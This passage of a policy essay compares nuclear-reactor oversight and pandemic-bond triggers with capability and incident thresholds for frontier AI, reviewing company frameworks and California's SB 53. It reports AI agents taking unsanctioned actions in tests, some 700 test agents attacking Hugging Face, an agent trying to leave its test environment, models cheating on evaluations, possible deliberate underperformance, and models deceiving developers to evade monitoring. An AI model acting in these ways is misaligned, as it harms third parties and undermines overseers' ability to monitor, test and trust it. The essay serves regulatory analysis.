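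The response also doesn't end just because the count falls. If the indicator returns to Green before inspectors have followed up, the NRC records a finding of the colour it had before, which keeps the case open. Otherwise, an operator could wait for old shutdowns to drop out of the one-year window without fixing their cause.

These triggers fire rarely. The Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey went from Green to White in 2016 after a fourth unplanned shutdown (Dave Lochbaum, *Reactor Oversight Process*, Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). In 2025, five of the 95 US reactors were in the second of the NRC's five performance categories, which also take inspection findings into account (Davies, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, 2026).

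Before adopting the indicators, the NRC tested them on 17 reactors that its managers had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished the best plants from the worst, but were less useful for plants in between. Some of the worst plants had design faults that no indicator measured, and the NRC left those for inspectors to find. Seventeen reactors is a small sample, but AI regulators don't yet have that many developers with agreed safety ratings to test incident counts against.

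### Counting by weight

Emergency equipment needs a different kind of count. A backup generator may have to start only a few times a year, so a badly maintained one can go a long time without failing, and a well-maintained one can fail once by chance. The NRC's older indicators used the same limits at every plant regardless of how much the equipment mattered to safety, and one failed support system could count against several other systems.

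In 2006, the NRC and the industry replaced them with an index for five types of safety system, including emergency power and cooling. The index estimates how much a system's time out of service and equipment failures over the past three years have together raised the core damage frequency above a baseline of normal performance. A system is rated White if the increase is above 1 in a million, Yellow above 1 in 100,000 and Red above 1 in 10,000, according to the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association.

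For important equipment that runs rarely, a single chance failure could push the index over the White limit. The method therefore caps the weight of a system's most significant failure at 5 in 10 million, half the White limit. With the cap, a failure that would otherwise add 1.5 in a million, enough to turn the system White on its own, leaves the system Green unless other problems add more than another 5 in 10 million. The cap doesn't apply when the uncapped index is above 1 in 100,000, so it can't hide a very large problem.

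A second rule sets a maximum number of failures for each system, because equipment that matters little to the overall risk could fail repeatedly without moving the index much. If the equipment exceeds that maximum, the system turns White even when the index is low.

The draft index in NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002) left inspectors to judge simultaneous failures and failures with a common cause. This gap matters for AI because an index that capped the weight of every first failure could miss a weakness shared by thousands of copies of the same model.

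The NRC weights near misses more directly in its accident precursor programme. A precursor can be an event, such as a shutdown or a loss of outside power, or a period when important equipment was broken. Analysts take what happened as given and calculate the probability that other things would also have gone wrong and damaged the core. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

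In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Twenty precursors with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each would add up to 2 in 10,000. A simple count would make the twenty small events look worse, although Davis-Besse was 30 times as serious as all of them together.

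But the hole at Davis-Besse was given its weight only after someone found it. In the NRC's earlier test of its indicators, the plant had received an average rating. Weighting helps a regulator judge the incidents people notice, but it can't make up for inspections that miss others.

Regulators can also combine weighted events across a whole industry. Rasmuson (2002) proposed one index for all American reactors that would weight each type of event by its contribution to risk. The index would help with events too rare at any one plant to show a trend. An expert panel could set the index's threshold from past experience and simulations.

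AI regulators can't calculate comparable weights, because they have no equivalent of the detailed models of how reactors fail. They could still rank incidents roughly by how many safeguards were left. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails is less worrying than one that gets out and is stopped only because an engineer happens to be watching. This ranking doesn't measure how much worse the second case is, but it may be enough to decide which incidents need an immediate response and which need one only if they form a pattern.

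### Triggers that fired late or never

The World Bank issued its pandemic bonds in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,000 people. Investors put up $320 million in return for high interest. If an outbreak met the conditions in the contract, the investors would lose some or all of the money, which would go to poor countries fighting the disease.

For Ebola, the bonds' payout conditions included at least 250 deaths, and at least 20 in a second country. An epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. A separate World Bank fund provided some cash. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, described the bonds in a 2019 article in *Nature* as "designed to fail in Ebola".

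The bonds did pay out for Covid-19, but late. The conditions for a coronavirus included a 12-week wait, a minimum number of deaths, spread to several countries and continued growth in cases. China reported the first cases to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019. The payment of about $196 million became due only in mid-April 2020, when the disease had killed about 150,000 people worldwide. If cases double every week, a 12-week wait allows an outbreak to grow about 4,000-fold.

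Each condition helped assure investors that they would lose money only in a real emergency, and a looser trigger would have made the bonds more expensive. But every added condition also makes the trigger more likely to miss a real emergency. If an emergency has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five. A condition based on confirmed deaths may also miss emergencies in the poorest countries, which are least able to test for a disease and so may appear to have fewer deaths than they do.

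The American test for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" also requires several conditions at once. Congress created this category in 1966 to help victims of a major accident. Once the regulator declares such an occurrence, the operator loses some of its legal defences, so victims no longer have to prove negligence. The test requires both a substantial release of radiation beyond the site and substantial harm there. A whole-body dose above 20 rem to someone outside the site would meet the first condition, for example. The second is met if five people die or need hospital treatment for radiation injuries within 30 days, or if the damage reaches $5 million.

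In March 1979, about half the core of one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Well over 100,000 people temporarily left their homes. But the containment building held most of the radioactive material, and investigators estimated that the highest possible dose outside the site was less than 0.1 rem, about 1/200 of the limit. In 1980, the NRC decided the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

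That decision is easier to defend than the bonds' failure in Congo. The rule was meant to speed up compensation for radiation injuries, and hardly anyone outside the plant had received a harmful dose. But a similar rule would be a poor safety warning. The worst accident in American nuclear power history did not trigger the compensation rule, because the rule measured harm to the public and not how close the reactor had come to causing much more. An AI law that counted only deaths or economic damage would also miss a dangerous system that someone stopped just in time.

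Ratings based on judgement can also miss dangers. According to Lochbaum, the NRC was grading plants A, B or C before the Three Mile Island accident, and it had given that plant B's.

### What is one incident?

An AI incident count can depend almost entirely on what is treated as one incident. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. A trigger set at 15 incidents would fire if each action counted as an incident, but not if each affected run did (10 incidents) or if the whole evaluation did (one incident).

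Runs are probably the best unit here, because actions within a run can have the same cause. A model that has broken one rule may break another to finish what it started. Counting runs also gives a rate, in this case 10 out of 122, or about 8%. If another tester found 20 such runs out of 1,220, the count would be twice as high but the rate only a fifth as high. The 8% is also uncertain, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

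The 8% rate applies only to runs like those in the test. Testers often choose situations that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, so multiplying the rate by the number of times people use a model in ordinary work would not give a reliable estimate of incidents there. A trigger that combined incidents from tests and ordinary use would also penalise a company for designing harder tests.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The incident count is about 700 if each participating agent counts as an incident, but one if each attack or each company attacked does. This attack would not have triggered a rule that required three attacks in a year, although a single attack by that many agents seems like a good reason to act.

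Counting each of the 700 agents separately would overstate how often such attacks happen, because the agents were communicating with each other and did not decide independently to join. A measure of frequency should count the attack once. The number of agents is useful as a measure of severity, since it gives some indication of how far bad behaviour can spread before anyone stops it. A law could therefore count attacks and also have a separate trigger for any single attack involving more than a certain number of agents.

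The law would also have to specify whether to count incidents per company or across the industry. If five companies each had two similar incidents in a year, none would reach a threshold of three per company, even though the industry had ten. An industry-wide count would capture that pattern, but no single company would clearly be responsible for responding.

Incident counts also depend on how much agents are used, and companies are using far more of them each year. If the rate of incidents per task halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents even though the systems have become safer. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether a company's safeguards are improving, and the total to limit the overall harm.

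Rates can also mislead when exposure is low. A reactor that ran for only 2,000 hours and shut down unexpectedly once would have a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours and turn White. The American reporting rules prevent this by not calculating a rate for reactors with fewer than 2,400 hours in the past year. At 2,400 hours, one shutdown gives a rate of 2.9, just below the limit. A newly released AI model would need a similar minimum, but a serious incident in its first week should still count, which is another reason to have a separate trigger for single grave events.

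### Incentives not to look

A count can fall because a system has become safer or because people are finding or reporting fewer of its failures. If the true number of incidents doubles while the share that people detect halves, the count doesn't change. Even a count of zero sets only a loose upper limit on the true rate, and only if someone would have noticed the incidents.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns are useful to count partly because they are hard to hide. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and the grid suddenly loses a large source of power. An AI incident may leave no trace except in a log that nobody reads. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents, but that requirement doesn't by itself make them search their logs.

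Counting incidents can make people less careful. The NRC's count of reactor shutdowns includes those that operators start by hand, and some in the industry warned that this might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tried a different indicator for six months but kept the old one, because the new one would probably have been more complicated and missed some shutdowns. AI regulators would face the same problem if they counted how often a company interrupts an agent or withdraws a model, because a cautious company could end up with the worst record.

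Another indicator measures how often plant staff make the right decisions in emergency drills, with a White limit of 90%. A plant can raise its score by holding more drills, which the NRC considered a benefit because drills are meant to provide practice. But a plant could also send the same well-rehearsed team to every drill, so the NRC added an indicator for the share of key staff who have recently taken part. Similarly, an AI regulator could ask how many of a company's agent runs somebody monitored, as well as how many incidents the monitoring found.

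The NRC's commissioners recently decided that a White inspection finding no longer moves a plant into a worse category if the operator identified it, although inspectors still follow it up (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This makes sense because an operator that searches hard for problems would otherwise look worse than one that doesn't. The change applies to inspection findings, not to the count of shutdowns.

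The same decision also made the system less sensitive, because several White results no longer add up to move a plant into the next category. Each White result means only a small loss of safety, so the change avoids overreacting to minor problems. But several minor problems can have one cause, such as poor maintenance, and the old rule could draw attention to that.

The NRC has also used falling counts to justify fewer inspections. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that the yearly number of accident precursors fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection findings and indicators worse than Green have been about 70% less common since 2015 than in 2000–2014. In March 2026, the commissioners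 voted for a revised programme that, with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

The declines in shutdowns and precursors are fairly good evidence of improvement. The NRC would learn of most shutdowns regardless of how much it inspected, and King notes that the criteria for precursors have stayed much the same. The decline in findings is weaker evidence, because the NRC relaxed some security thresholds during that time and because inspectors can report only what they look for. In future, cutting inspection hours could reduce findings even if plants were no safer. If the NRC then took that decline as proof that plants were safer, it could wrongly cut inspections again.

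An AI regulator could estimate how many incidents a company misses by planting fake ones. Suppose outside testers secretly added 100 staged incidents to a company's logs, and its monitors caught 50. If real incidents were equally easy to spot, the company would be missing about half of them, and the regulator could lower the trigger to compensate. But testers can stage only the kinds of incident they think of, and a system that tries to hide what it is doing may be much harder to catch.

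## Can measures of capability or computing power stand in for probability?

A count of incidents stays at zero until something goes wrong, but a company can test a model's capabilities before anyone uses it. A capability threshold can therefore trigger action earlier. As with the limits on reactor shutdowns, someone still has to estimate the risk, but only once, when setting the threshold.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability level

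Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with an acceptable level of risk and working back to the level of capability at which the modelled risk would exceed it. Regulators would then set the trigger below that capability level to leave a safety margin.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each covers one type of attacker, target and method. The expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it.

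The analysts first estimated these quantities for attackers without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking exercises up to a certain difficulty. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between.

Here is the same kind of calculation with invented numbers. Without AI, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year. Each attempt has to pass three stages, with a 20% chance of passing each, so 0.8% of attempts succeed. Each of the eight successful attempts causes $5 million of damage, for a total of $40 million a year. The limit on expected damage is $500 million a year.

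| Exercises the model can solve | Attempts per year | Chance of passing each stage | Expected damage | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 20% | $40 million | $190 million |
| Level 1 | 1,200 | 22% | $64 million | $300 million |
| Level 2 | 1,500 | 28% | $165 million | $780 million |
| Level 3 | 2,000 | 35% | $430 million | $2.0 billion |
| Level 4 | 3,000 | 45% | $1.4 billion | $6.4 billion |

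If the experts' best guesses are right, the damage first exceeds the limit at level 4. The upper estimates in the last column allow for errors in five inputs: the number of attempts, the three stages and the damage per success. If the experts are 90% sure that the true value of each input lies between half and twice their guess, and their errors are independent, some errors cancel out. The upper end of the range for the total is then 2^√5, or about 4.7, times the best guess. That puts level 2 over the limit, so a regulator who wanted to be 95% sure of staying below $500 million would set the trigger two levels lower than the best guesses suggest.

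If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 2⁵, or 32. The upper estimate is then about $1.3 billion even without AI, so no capability threshold could meet the limit. The size of the margin therefore depends on whether the inputs are independent. SaferAI's models assume they are, but nobody has tested this, and it is hard to be sure of when the same nine people estimated the effect of AI from the same exercises.

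Extrapolating from exercises to real attacks also relies entirely on expert judgement. Some of SaferAI's experts said the exercise they were shown had little to do with the stage of the attack they had to estimate. Simply multiplying the factors together also doesn't account for how people react. Profitable attacks attract more criminals, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences.

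Another option is to describe the AI model to experts and ask them to estimate the total damage directly. They could then take such reactions into account, but each might imagine a different attack. Estimating each stage separately at least shows where experts disagree. It can also hide disagreement, because experts who agree about every stage may still think that multiplying the estimates gives the wrong total.

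*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible tool, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the values of the variables that influence it. The paper applies it to phishing, where attackers send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can help attackers write more convincing messages, tailor them to the victim and send more of them, but it can also help filters catch them.

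Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people fall for 3% of generic messages and 12% of personalised ones. If AI lets attackers personalise 60% of their messages instead of 5%, the share of all messages that succeed rises from about 3.5% to 8.4%. If a trial later shows that people fall for 20% of personalised messages, the analyst changes that one number and gets 13%. The network can also include a common cause that makes several stages easier at once, which SaferAI's product leaves out, but this requires more estimates. An outcome that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities, and for new kinds of attack most of them would come from experts again.

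Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that companies can tell when they are approaching one. They present their network as a way to find such thresholds but don't propose a specific one.

### Tripwires and the hardest tests

Companies didn't derive their first capability thresholds in this way. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that companies published the thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He doesn't blame them, because thorough research could have taken years while the models kept improving. He proposes criteria for "tripwires", meaning capabilities that would require strong and possibly expensive safeguards.

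Karnofsky proposes that a tripwire should be a capability that might emerge fairly soon and that corresponds to a plausible way of causing harm. It should require safeguards that are hard to put in place, since nobody needs to commit to easy ones in advance. Without those safeguards, there should be a "nontrivial" chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a "substantial" chance of more than $10 billion. He suggests six tripwires, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction and the ability to automate AI research.

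The criteria set a minimum severity but describe probability only in words. If "nontrivial" means 1% and "substantial" means 10%, both come to an expected loss of at least $1 billion. A reader who takes "nontrivial" to mean 0.1% would include many more capabilities.

Karnofsky's other idea is the limit evaluation, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could run in principle. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, so it would mainly serve as a standard for judging cheaper ones. A cheaper test is useful if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit evaluation too. Once models pass the cheaper tests, those tests no longer provide evidence that the models lack the capability, and somebody has to run the limit evaluation.

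Running the test a few times would leave the success rate very uncertain. If three amateurs try and all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound. After 30 failures it could still be 10%, and a group that made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The test measures something much closer to the harm than a quiz does, but it produces far fewer data points.

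The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for using capability thresholds anyway. One is the lack of failure data for AI. Another is that these thresholds let a company prepare for a danger that doesn't exist yet, without spending on safeguards too early or starting on them too late.

Under most company policies, when a model reaches this threshold, the company must judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It considers the model's capabilities, the strength of the safeguards and how well society could cope with an attack. The company therefore still has to judge probability when it decides whether to release the model, though it usually doesn't put a number on it.

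The judgement also depends on the baseline. If a company compares its model with whatever is already available, the baseline rises with every release, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Fixing the baseline at a given year, such as 2023, avoids this but holds a careful company to a standard that its competitors may ignore.

### What the current frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by what a model could do itself or help people do. One threshold covers new chemical and biological weapons that could cause at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The threshold specifies the attacker, the task and the severity, but not the probability of an attack.

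The threshold for automated research is more numerical. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

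Even this threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and revised it in July. One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made research much faster but other causes slowed it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The company admits that it has had difficulty turning this idea into a measurable rule.

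Anthropic's experience with safety margins is similar. Its first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed the tests could be scaled up six times before it reached a dangerous capability. A year later, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to check for this buffer and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the number and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

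OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Models can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) describes how companies can show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, companies define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add other measures such as risk estimates. They must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

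| Framework | What the company measures | Safety margin | If tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities and, for some risks, how people use the model | No fixed size | It argues the case in a published risk report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capabilities in three areas | No fixed size | It has tightened controls while it ran more tests |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability levels | Alerts before a level is reached | An alert leads to a closer assessment |
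| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risk tiers, mainly capabilities | Required, but the company chooses the size | The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |

The Code is the strictest about margins, but it lets each company decide how large they should be. It has also widened the range of risks that companies cover. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. The framework includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas OpenAI's own policy tracks.

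### When a company "cannot rule out" a capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

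In response to the preliminary evaluations, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent for dangerous actions. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

A rule that waited for proof would have taken effect 25 days later, because it gives the company the benefit of the doubt. Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A rule that applies when tests show the capability would not take effect, but a rule that applies unless tests rule it out would. The second rule also gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, since weak tests can't rule out the capability.

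"Rule out" still needs a definition, because no test can exclude a capability with certainty. A law could, for example, require assessors to put the chance that a model exceeds the capability limit below 5%, which would make it a rule about probability. OpenAI decided for itself how much doubt was too much. It chose caution with Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have done the same with slightly weaker evidence.

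A bigger difficulty is that ruling out a capability gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. It published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised to do so for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one.

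That was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, but it was easy because the company only had to produce a report. If the company had been required to halt development, it would have had a strong reason to find the evidence conclusive.

### Measurements that depend on the scoring

Capability tests can be as uncertain as risk estimates. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

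The two higher figures would set off a trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week, but the lowest would not. Running more tasks wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what counts as success. The estimate is lower if cheated tasks count as failures than if they count as successes. Either choice could mislead a regulator, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a way around the test may itself be a dangerous skill.

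OpenAI has since proposed a measure that looks more objective. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the probability it gives to the correct next piece of text is typically one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower figure. (Formally, it is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next.)

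Perplexity takes few resources to measure and is continuous, so a company could see a threshold approaching. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. Perplexity is also a less direct measure of harm than a hacking test, because two models could predict text equally well even if only one could help someone make a virus.

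### Why computing power is only a first filter

Training compute avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to decide whether the model cheated. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year because researchers find better training methods.

If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a company can match this year's model with a third of the computation next year and less than 4% of it in three years. A capability that now takes 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would then take about 4 × 10²³, so a fixed threshold would miss the later model. As companies train larger models, more models also exceed the threshold, including ones that are harmless by the standards of the day.

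Regulators could adjust for gains in efficiency by using "effective compute", which multiplies the actual computation by the gain. But somebody would have to measure the gain, which would remove much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive. Effective compute would also leave out improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic's 2024 policy accounted for these by requiring a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of such improvements.

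Compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. A small model trained on virology could be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general one. These limitations matter little if crossing the threshold only leads to testing, but they would matter a great deal if crossing it led to a ban or if models below it received no scrutiny.

### No stated limit on the remaining risk

None of these measures shows how much risk a company accepts once its safeguards are in place. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' policies from 2023 to March 2025 and found that none of the policies stated this. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, but speak only for themselves. They believe that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster.

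Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate their chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, failing to detect it, or failing to find adequate safeguards, and then to estimate the risk that remains after everything they have done. If each of the three failures had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. They also object that companies treat test results as if they showed everything a model can do. A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly.

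Collman and colleagues accept that any number would be a guess, but think a published guess is still useful because others can criticise it and the company can update it. Their argument is persuasive for the chance of failing to detect a capability, which a company could measure by hiding a known capability in a model and asking testers to find it. It is much less persuasive for dangers nobody has thought of, because neither the company nor its critics would have anything to base the estimate on.

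The industry replies that companies shouldn't decide alone how much risk society accepts, and the Frontier Model Forum wants a public debate to settle the question. But the public can hardly have that debate until someone states a specific level of risk.

Anthropic has since partly met the objection. Its current policy requires a report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The policy still sets no maximum level of risk, and the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. It requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model has reached the automated-research threshold and the public report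 omits important information.

### Do commitments hold when they bind?

A threshold is useful only if the company acts when a model crosses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a narrower one in February 2026.

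Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If three companies each caused a third of the risk and one of them paused, the total would fall by at most a third, and by less if its customers moved to the other two. The careless companies would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

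Anthropic still commits to delaying models that reach the automated-research threshold in two cases. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and Anthropic must then at least match those safeguards. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the total risk would be greatest, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. Its board and the trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky.

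Critics saw this as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Collman and colleagues had already noticed that an earlier revision dropped the original policy's commitment to manage Anthropic's finances so that it could afford a pause. The new policy adds public safety goals, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic describes them as ambitions, not binding commitments.

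Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023. A company that makes an unconditional promise and withdraws it as the burden of keeping it gets closer gives outsiders less reason to rely on its next one. The conditional promise may be easier to keep, but outsiders will find it hard to check because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is more encouraging in one respect, because it shows that a leading company can stop work, at least for a while, without a law forcing it to. OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra in August and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost".

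Only the August pause followed from a capability threshold, and it covered only work that didn't meet the new security rules. InfoCom links the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but says this was unrelated to any security incident.

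OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework soon after a model approached the highest level. The revision was under way by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It could make the rules stricter, and the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI good reasons to revise them. But a company that can rewrite a threshold when a model reaches it isn't bound by that threshold the way an aircraft manufacturer is bound by aviation rules. OpenAI now asks for shared standards because it doesn't know whether its competitors are taking similar precautions, but its proposal leaves open who would enforce those standards.

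## How do current laws and bills word their triggers?

A company can't rewrite a statute when one of its models reaches a threshold, but a legislature has to word the threshold so that a court can apply it. The American laws on frontier AI describe the harm much more exactly than its probability.

### Two definitions in California's law

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has separate definitions for the risks companies must manage and the incidents they must report.

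A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

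California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. The developer must follow the framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The law does not require the developer to stop if it finds a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state therefore enforces thresholds that the developer wrote, and the developer can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

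The company must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

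The company must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If criminals stole the weights of a model that can guide people through making a virus, the theft would not qualify, and neither deadline would apply, until it led to a death or injury. Even then, the company would have to report the theft only if it learned of the connection.

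The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is another hard case, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage from it. Under SB 53, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it could also have argued that the test was "designed to elicit this behavior".

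### More than 50 deaths, but how likely?

An earlier draft set the limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version lowered the number of people to 50 and added serious injuries, but kept the dollar figure. If the two thresholds are meant to represent equal harm, each death or serious injury now counts as much as $20 million in property damage. Lost share value doesn't count as property damage.

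The floor applies to a single incident. If criminals used the same model for five separate cyberattacks that each did $300 million of damage, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would exceed the floor.

The wording on causation is better than it first appears. A model has to "materially contribute" to the harm, which is easier to show than that the harm would not have happened without it, and which can be true even if the attacker could have used another company's model. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if the public source is something "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. This avoids most of what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep" for information, but the exclusion doesn't mention what models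 do as agents.

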